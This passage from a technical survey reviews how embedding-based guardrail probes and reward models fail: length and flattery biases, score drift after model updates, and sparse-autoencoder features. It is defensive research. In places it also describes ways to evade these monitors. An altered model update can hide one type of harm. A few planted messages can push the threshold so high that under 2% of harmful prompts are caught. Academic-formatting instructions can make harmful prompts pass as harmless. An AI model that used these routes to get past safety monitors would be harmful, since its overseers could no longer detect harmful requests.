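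This is good evidence that the training data, rather than probes as such, causes much of the problem. Training a TF-IDF classifier on the data used to retrain the probes also cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%. However, the retrained probes missed more plain-text attacks in new applications, where their scores were lower overall.

The difference is also smaller at a strict threshold. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications. At that threshold, the usual probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in familiar applications, and the new probe flagged 2%. The usual probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The better-regularised classifier caught 91% with the old data and 95% with the new data.

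Length could become a shortcut in toxic chat too, for instance if most long training messages are jailbreaks. Even when a classifier hasn't learned this shortcut, length can cause errors because it shifts the last-token vectors, an effect Ronchetti studied. On a set of question-answering texts, Ronchetti compared the average vector of short, acceptable examples with that of new acceptable texts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.84 when the new texts were short and 0.25 when they were long. Some of that drop may be because the long texts came from different sources.

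Classifiers using last-token vectors did little better than chance at detecting harmful prompts among long prompts from Aegis 2.0. The harmful prompts were still recognisable, since a small text encoder that read only the first 256 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.785.

### Length, style and tone in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied five properties of responses one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per property, a language model rewrote a response to increase the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out most of the other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people then judged each pair.

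Models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists is not clearly a fault, because people chose lists about as often. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 12.6% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. Their average disagreement rate across all five properties was 39.4%. With 100 pairs per property, the rate for any one property can be off by about 10 percentage points.

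The reward models preferred flattering responses about as often as people did but disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs, so matching the overall rate isn't enough. Commercial language models used as judges preferred flattery about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response used lists, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That rate would justify a weight of only about 0.18 for jargon, yet in the controlled pairs the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. Across the five properties, the correlation with preference averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

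To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected response had more of the unwanted property. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the new pairs made the models' preference for these two properties weaker than people's.

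Some newer reward models have also overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of wrong and correct answers to maths questions, which averaged 184 and 171 words respectively. It then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older model built on DeBERTa barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones at similar lengths, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, scored the wrong answer higher more often when the correct one was padded.

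The five models favoured confident answers. When Fein and colleagues began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge.

To test agreement with users, the researchers took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 31%. These tests used questions with checkable answers, so the effects on advice or creative writing could differ.

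Fein and colleagues reduced the biases towards length and confidence by subtracting the direction in the embedding that separates, for example, long answers from short ones. This reduced the correlation between length and reward to almost zero on maths questions, but accuracy at choosing the best of 64 answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for the bias towards agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones.

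Reducing one bias during training can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot against the Skywork reward model with a length penalty of 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open factual questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The experiment covers one chatbot and one reward model, with four runs per setting, so how often this happens elsewhere is unknown.

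### Shortcuts and imperfect cues

Length is often a real but imperfect sign of quality, since a longer answer may contain an extra step that the user needs. Lamparth and colleagues call a property spurious if average true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all other measured properties are fixed. By this definition, length is spurious only if the other measurements capture everything useful that longer answers tend to contain.

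Preference data can't show whether people choose longer answers because they contain more useful information or because length impresses them, since the labels would look the same. A developer therefore has to decide what should count as quality. Fein and colleagues did so by requiring that padding not change the choice between a right and a wrong answer, but they did not require rewards to be unrelated to length.

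In toxic chat detection, the written policy determines whether a feature is direct evidence of toxicity or only a cue. Jailbreak wording, for example, is direct evidence under ToxicChat's rules but only a cue under WildGuardMix's, which allow it for harmless purposes. Zaratiana and colleagues found that many of GLiGuard's apparent false alarms were texts that arguably should be flagged, though whether they should be also depends on the policy.

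A policy may also forbid a useful cue. If insults often mention a certain group, the group's name predicts toxicity in that traffic, and using it could lower the total number of errors. But the extra false alarms would affect people who talk about that group, often its own members. Optimizing for accuracy alone would not prevent this, so the policy has to rule it out.

### How to check for shortcuts

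1. Train a baseline that doesn't use the language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists properties that are easy to count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. If a logistic regression on such counts does nearly as well as the embedding classifier, the test set is too easy to show what the classifier has learned.

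2. Build matched pairs that differ in one property. For toxicity, swap the name of one group for another, put a harmless request into a jailbreak template, or add harmless text to a short message. For reward models, the seven properties in *BiasReducer* (2026) are a useful start: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and flattery. Have people confirm that the policy gives both versions the same label, or that both responses are equally good. Include some pairs in which the label should change, because a classifier that gives every text the same score would pass all the other tests.

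3. Measure how much the score changes and how often the decision changes. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models by rewriting the chosen response and recomputing its lead over the rejected one. A developer can rewrite the rejected response instead. In the two-response example, shortening the worse response by two units moves the better one's lead from −0.4 to 0.4, a change of 0.8 that reverses the verdict. *DynaCF* records only the size of the change, but it is worth keeping the sign as well, to tell a preference for length from a penalty on it. With 400 pairs, the share of changed decisions is accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

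4. Test on data from another source without changing the threshold. Poor results may come from a different definition of harm as well as from a shortcut, so read a sample of the errors before deciding. As Lin and colleagues found with ToxicChat, a classifier can do well on its own data and badly on real chats.

5. Compare error rates by subgroup. Measure the false-positive rate separately for harmless messages that mention each social group, contain alarming words, or are unusually long. This takes a lot of data: to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%, a developer needs about 435 harmless messages in each group. Check the miss rates too, since a classifier can achieve equal false-positive rates by ignoring real abuse of one group.

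6. Look for shortcuts that nobody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and uses rewrites to filter out those that don't hold up. From 50 response pairs, it produced six candidate shortcuts for one reward model. Readable features offer another way to find them, and have revealed a reliance on academic formatting that a later section describes.

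7. For a reward model, repeat the measurements on the responses it selects or trains a chatbot to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend using at least two different chatbots and tracking length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

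## What happens when the underlying language model is updated

An embedding classifier's weights are fitted to the vectors of one language model. When a developer fine-tunes or replaces that model, the same message produces a different vector, but the classifier keeps its old weights and threshold. It may then stop ranking toxic messages above harmless ones, which lowers AUROC. Or the ranking may stay the same while the scores shift, so the classifier flags more or fewer messages at the same threshold.

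Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about which of these to expect. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that tiny changes to embeddings reduce AUROC to chance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that real updates barely change AUROC but can multiply false alarms by fifteen. Shire and Kim's study is the better guide because it measured real updates, and because several of Sahoo and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with their own formulas.

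### A simulated collapse

Sahoo and colleagues trained logistic regression on last-token embeddings of 7,000 online comments, half of them toxic, from small Qwen models. They then added an artificial change to test embeddings of length 1, rather than updating the language model, scaled the results back to length 1 and applied the old classifier. With random noise of 0.028 in each coordinate, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. In 72% of its errors, the classifier still gave the wrong label a probability above 0.8.

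Adding random noise of 0.02 per coordinate to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree that the paper describes. In 896 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. A turn of 1 degree would need noise of only about 0.0006 per coordinate.

Their explanation of the collapse also predicts much less damage than they report. They assume a typical score of 1 and calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, which they say is close to the level at which classification fails. But at that ratio the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a score of 1 would change sign only about 5% of the time.

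In one test, the researchers added the same vector v to every embedding and reported that AUROC fell to about 0.5, as in other tests. This is the most puzzling result, because adding v changes a linear classifier's score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·v, which moves every text's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Scaling the vectors back to length 1 disturbs the ranking only slightly, since v had a random direction and a length of at most 0.15. AUROC should therefore have stayed near its starting value. The most likely explanation is an error in the code or a difference between the experiment and its written description.

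Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not resemble real updates. Tsatsos (2026) tested real ones in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to an instruction-tuned chat model and a "distilled" model derived from each. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Distillation rotated the vectors of individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, about as much as the simulated noise did. But the change in AUROC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and from −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models.

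The difference is probably that an update moves similar texts in similar ways, whereas independent noise moves each text separately and changes their order. Tsatsos also found that the updates had turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple model with normally distributed scores, a classifier whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, slightly more than the angles predicted. This may be because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so didn't affect the score.

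Sahoo and colleagues claim that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. In all four of Tsatsos's model families, a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model did better than one trained on the corresponding base model.

### How real updates affect the threshold

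Shire and Kim trained logistic regression on averaged token vectors from a middle layer and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a successor and changed nothing else. They made 18 comparisons, using 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows seven of these comparisons, and its second column gives the false-positive rate after the update as a multiple of the rate before it.

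| Update | False positives | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
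| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, one training stage to the next | × 0.8 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the Mistral update in the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's multiple is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.)

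Suppose this classifier had the same error rates on 10,000 chats, of which 7.1% were toxic. Before the update, it would correctly flag 281 chats and wrongly flag 94, a precision of 75%. After the update, it would correctly flag 562 and wrongly flag about 1,400, a precision of 29%.

The last row is more worrying because the classifier missed most harmful prompts, where before it had caught nearly three quarters. False alarms also almost vanished, so users would have few blocked harmless messages to complain about, and an operator could easily overlook the failure.

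In Shire and Kim's first group, which covers updates to base models, false positives at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second group, mostly updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, they at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so these results don't prove that later updates are safer. The change in false positives also depended on the classifier's design. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 chat models, false positives more than doubled with averaged vectors but fell by at least half with the last token's vector and a newly selected layer.

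### Why AUROC misses the change

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. But it can raise the scores of many harmless texts above a fixed threshold.

If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1.01% of them reach lies 2.32 standard deviations above their mean. For 15.12% to reach the same threshold, it must lie only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the spread stays the same, a rise of about 1.3 standard deviations in the mean explains the whole increase. The rise in detection of harmful prompts from 39.6% to 79.1% corresponds to a similar shift in their scores, about 1.1 of their own standard deviations, which is why the ranking hardly changed.

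Real updates often change the spread as well as the mean. Shire and Kim tested how well these two quantities explain the change in the false positive rate, using 63 comparisons across several layers. The shift in the mean alone reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of comparisons, and including the change in spread raised this to 90.5%. Both figures were lower among the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed substantially, at 41% (nine comparisons) for the mean alone and 77% (17 comparisons) with the spread included.

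False positives can change especially sharply in relative terms when the threshold is strict, because few harmless messages score above it and many score just below. When Shire and Kim set the threshold at 5% instead, false positives doubled or halved in six of the 18 comparisons, down from eleven at the stricter threshold, though the worst case was still a fivefold increase.

Drift can also affect some kinds of harmless message more than others. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the classifier flagged the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words, more than twice as often. Tsatsos found a similar pattern with his probes at their default threshold. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

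Even brief fine-tuning can cause drift. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for 25 steps on data about safe behaviour, and at the worst layer the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions gave a rate of at most 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the contrast suggests safety updates deserve particular attention. They may change the same parts of the embedding that a toxicity classifier uses.

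### When the ranking also gets worse

AUROC fell further in other experiments. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts, on a Gemma and a Qwen chat model. He then tested the probes after twelve kinds of update to the models, for 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, was nearly harmless, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did much more harm. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had been quantised first. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

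A small loss of AUROC can hide a larger loss of recall at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold cannot recover that recall, because Duan's comparison already holds the false-positive rate at 1%.

It is unclear why these losses are so much larger than Shire and Kim's. Duan read the last token's vector at six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and chose the best layer for each model, which may partly explain the difference. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.11 at other layers. The two studies also used different training data and models.

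The information about harm usually survives fine-tuning, even when the old classifier performs poorly on the new embeddings. In a sample of 42 cases, a probe retrained on the new embeddings recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. He passed the same texts through both models, fitted a linear map from the new vectors to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped vectors. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though he counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

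The threshold still needs to be checked when such a map is used. Shire and Kim fitted two versions of the map on their first group of updates. The false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine comparisons with one version and in six of the nine with the other.

A classifier does perform no better than chance when a developer moves it to an unrelated model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transferred probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose vectors have the same length. The probes predicted whether a guard model would judge an exchange unsafe. On ToxicChat prompts, AUROC was 0.50 in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The two companies trained their models separately, so a coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the same coordinate in the other.

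Bakker and Louizos avoided this problem by describing each text by the angles between its embedding and those of 600 reference texts, which they passed through both models. A probe trained on these angles transferred with an AUROC of 0.90 from Llama to Mistral and 0.82 from Mistral to Llama. But the method is unreliable. On another dataset, the transfer from Mistral to Llama still did worse than guessing. The method is most useful when a developer cannot share the labelled data with whoever runs the new model.

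A developer who has kept the labelled messages can retrain the classifier. A label such as "toxic" describes the message, so it remains valid under a new language model. The developer only has to compute new embeddings and fit the logistic regression again, which takes little compute for a dataset the size of ToxicChat. Sahoo and colleagues' advice to retrain after every update is therefore reasonable, even though their simulation is weak evidence for it. The developer still has to set a new threshold for the retrained classifier.

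None of these studies tested reward models. An update that shifts every reward by the same amount does not affect the difference between two rewards, but an update that changes their spread does. If an update doubled every reward, a gap of 0.4 between two responses would become 0.8, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response would rise from 60% to 69% with no new evidence about people's preferences.

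### What to do after an update

1. Prepare before the first update. Store several thousand harmless messages from the same kind of traffic used to set the threshold, the labelled training messages, and some labelled harmful messages for each type of harm. Keep the texts themselves, because the new model has to read them. Keep harmless messages that sound harmful as a separate group.

2. Pass the harmless messages through the new model before it goes live, and count how many reach the old threshold. Do the same after changing the chat template or system prompt, since these also change the embeddings. In 156 comparisons across many layers, Shire and Kim found that this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly raised an alarm in 11% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2%. With only 1,000 messages and a 1% rate,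 chance alone can easily produce a count anywhere from five to 18.

3. If the rate has moved, set the threshold again in the same way as before, using the stored harmless messages' new scores. This brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in Shire and Kim's first group. It doesn't always restore detection. After the worst Mistral update, the classifier with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

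It is better not to set the threshold so that it flags the same share of live traffic as before. If the share of harmful messages rises from 1% to 5% between the two periods, this method treats the extra harmful messages as drift and raises the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection on the Aegis 2.0 prompts then fell to between 20% and 23%.

4. Run the labelled harmful messages at the new threshold and compare recall with the old model's, separately for each type of harm. If it has fallen noticeably, retrain the classifier. This check also protects against an update that someone has deliberately altered to hide one type of harm, which can leave the overall AUROC and false-positive rate looking normal. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 examples of each type and detected all eight altered models in which recall for the targeted type had clearly fallen, including at least five that the other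 two checks missed. They designed this check after seeing the results of the attack, and nobody tried to evade it, so its success rate may be lower in practice. The examples should stay secret.

5. Protect the stored harmless messages from tampering. The threshold depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring 1% of them, so a few harmful messages planted there can push it far too high. In Shire and Kim's tests, ten such messages among 1,000 left the classifier catching less than 2% of harmful prompts after the reset. Limit who can edit the set, verify before each use that it hasn't changed, and have someone read the highest-scoring messages before accepting a new threshold. With 1,000 stored messages, reading the top 20 takes only a few minutes.

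## Breaking an embedding into readable features

Logistic regression on a Gemma-2B embedding has 2,048 weights, one per coordinate. These weights reveal very little about what the classifier relies on, because each coordinate mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the embedding into parts, called features, that people can often describe in words. Researchers disagree about whether a classifier built on these features is also more accurate.

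### Why one coordinate has several meanings

Suppose a model's embeddings have only two coordinates but need to represent three concepts. Violence could have the direction (1, 0), medicine (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking (−0.5, −0.87). A text strongly about medicine, at strength 2, has the embedding (−1.0, 1.7). The first coordinate is positive for violence and negative for medicine and cooking, so a classifier's weight on it affects the scores of texts about all three.

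*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls this use of overlapping directions superposition.

Superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once. A text about both medicine and cooking, each at strength 1, would have the embedding (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of violence. Real embeddings have far more dimensions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in this example, so a model can store many more than 2,048 concepts with little interference.

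### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the embedding x into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of harmful prompts in several languages, uses the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's vector. The decoder multiplies every feature's vector by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. It needs a large amount of text to run through the language model, but no labels.

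The SAE has to rebuild each embedding using only a few features at a time. This limit favors vectors that match recurring concepts, because such a vector can rebuild part of many embeddings with a single activation in each. Training for reconstruction alone would not produce readable features, since a large dictionary can rebuild an embedding in many meaningless ways.

One way to enforce this is to add a penalty on activation size to the loss, but the penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. The Top-K rule avoids that problem by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero. In the two-coordinate example, the encoder multiplies the embedding (−1.0, 1.7) by each concept's direction, which gives about −1 for violence, 2 for medicine and −1 for cooking. With K = 1, only the medicine activation is kept, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87),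 which is the original embedding.

Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with 512,000 features and K = 64 on GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. About one feature in 8,000 is active on any token. A fixed K can be too small for a complicated passage and too large for a simple one. For their classifiers, they replaced the Top-K rule with a single activation threshold, chosen so that 64 features were active on average. With a threshold, a monitor can compute only the features it needs, whereas Top-K has to compare all 512,000.

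Under the Top-K rule, only the selected features affect the reconstruction, so training adjusts only those. A feature that never ranks among the top K stays useless, and researchers call it dead. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports the share of features that never activate during training as one measure of an SAE's quality. In Tillman and Mossing's settings, a feature counts as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. A small extra loss then trains 512 dead features at a time to reconstruct what the active ones missed, which can bring some of them back into use. A feature for a very rare topic could meet the same definition without being useless.

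### Good reconstruction and missing concepts

A low reconstruction loss doesn't prove that the SAE has found the concepts the language model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

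Even when an SAE finds a concept, it may not represent it with a single feature. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a general one. Instead of one "insult" feature, for example, the SAE might have separate features for insults about intelligence, appearance and nationality. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some examples of the concept, because a more specific feature already represents them. The general insult feature might not activate on insults about nationality, so a developer can't conclude from its activation of zero that a message contains no insult.

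### Describing a feature, and getting it wrong

Training produces numbered vectors without names. The usual way to name them is to run a large collection of text through the language model and the SAE, collect the passages that activate each feature most, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind prompt a language model to describe a feature from passages that activate it strongly, passages that activate it more weakly and random passages that don't activate it. To score the description, they ask a language model to use it to predict how strongly new, unlabelled passages would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

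A plain average of these scores can make an SAE look more readable than it is. Suppose 99 features each activate on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, while one activates on half of all tokens and scores 0. The plain average is 0.79. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each score by how often its feature activates, which lowers the average to 0.13.

Descriptions of individual features can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who read only the description would probably have dismissed the feature as a shortcut.

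A feature's description can also be correct but leave out an important limit. Another feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in sentences translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's label as a hypothesis and rate the evidence for it. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected top examples. It is stronger if the label predicts activations on new texts, and strongest if the label also holds up on difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. A developer could test the label "threats of violence" on a film plot, a news report, a figure of speech such as "my boss will kill me", and a threat that contains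 no violent words.

### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

In an early test of features as classifier inputs, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained logistic regression to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either raw embeddings or features from middle layers of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used each feature's maximum activation over all tokens. On the synthetic test sets, features did about as well as raw embeddings or slightly better. On the prompts written by people, raw embeddings from Sonnet did slightly better than features.

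The feature classifier most clearly outperformed the raw-embedding classifier on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of letters and digits, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. The SAE used in this test was trained mostly on biology text. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message shorthand also changed the label from the raw-embedding classifier, but not the one from the feature classifier.

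Bricken and colleagues then looked at which features had the largest weights. One feature that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as the length of a paper or the use of italics. It was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless. The feature is a shortcut, because formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

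When the researchers set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier, its scores fell on several of the synthetic test sets. Those test sets had the same flaw as the training data, so the drop shows only how well formatting predicts their labels, not that the feature is useful. Suppose a test set of 1,000 prompts includes 120 that ask for academic formatting, and 108 of those are harmless. If the classifier has no other useful information about these 120, it can use the formatting feature to label 108 correctly. Without the feature, it would get about 60 right by guessing, and its accuracy on the whole set would fall by about 4.8 percentage points.

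Two other results are better evidence. Removing the feature made almost no difference on human-written prompts. When formatting instructions were added to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw classifier classified almost all of them as harmless. The raw classifier had evidently learned the same shortcut, though this was not visible in its weights.

### Do features make a classifier more accurate?

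Four studies from 2025 tested the question more thoroughly, and two of them favour features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, classified toxic texts, jailbreaks and harmful prompts with Gemma 2 models. Tillman and Mossing tested classifiers on harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets on many subjects, and Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks.

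| Study | Features given to the classifier | Raw embedding compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallifant and colleagues | All, summed over tokens, then set to 0 or 1 | Last token | Features usually ahead |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000, maximum over tokens | Last token; maximum and average also tried | Features ahead on most tasks, given enough data |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128, last token; maximum over tokens in one test | Last token, five kinds of classifier; attention-weighted in one test | Features rarely ahead |
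| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50, maximum over tokens or one fixed token | Linear classifier | Features behind on new data |

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues collected features from the whole text but took the raw embedding from the last token only, so their feature classifier may have won because it used more of the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token for both, features beat raw embeddings on one of 46 datasets (2.2%). Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised that to nine (19.6%). When the raw classifier also used all tokens, through an attention-weighted average, features won on four (8.7%). With so few wins, the exact rates are uncertain.

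Tillman and Mossing tried simple pooling for raw embeddings. Averaging made the results much worse, and taking the maximum of each coordinate also hurt them, but less. That makes sense, because the maximum of a feature's activation shows that a concept appeared somewhere, whereas the maximum of a coordinate with several meanings shows very little. They did not test an attention-weighted average, so their result shows only that features beat simple classifiers on raw embeddings, not that they beat the best ones.

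Pooling cannot be the whole explanation because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, Gallifant's and Kantamneni's teams both studied it, and their experiments also differed in datasets, feature selection and classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues used every feature, while Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128. The comparison is unclear even within Gallifant's study. In tests of toxicity detection with varying amounts of training data, the full set of features scored an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, raw embeddings 0.80 to 0.85, and small subsets of features 0.75 to 0.80. In tests that transferred classifiers between languages, the full set had the highest peak scores, but the small subsets had a higher average. A developer can't count on getting the peak score, because finding the best configuration requires labelled data from the new language.

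Summing over tokens may also make the feature list partly reflect text length, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. A feature counts as present if its summed activation exceeds 1, and a longer text has more tokens to add to that sum. The study doesn't examine this effect.

How much pooling helps also depends on where the evidence is in the text. Smith and colleagues found that taking the maximum over tokens was only slightly better than reading one token near the end of the user's message. They suggest that the model gathers information about harm at that point. Tillman and Mossing found something similar with film reviews, where classifiers that read only the last token did best.

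### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that SAE features help classifiers most on unfamiliar data. Supporters of SAEs expected this because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of unreadable coordinates.

Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks not seen in training. The classifier built on the raw embedding reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the test prompts. No single feature was enough to fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data well but did worse on the test prompts than the one using the raw embedding.

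One cause is that the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings as rebuilt by the SAE, instead of the originals. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the second loss to 0.039. Bricken and colleagues had found a related effect. Wherever their classifier on features did worse, adding the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to rebuild closed the gap. A classifier on that leftover part alone did about as well as the one on features. Adding the leftover part therefore regains accuracy, but it makes part of the classifier unreadable again.

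Kantamneni and colleagues also found that feature classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts. The living-room feature shows how that can happen. Tillman and Mossing report otherwise favourable results for features, but in two of their four tests, features transferred worse than last-token embeddings.

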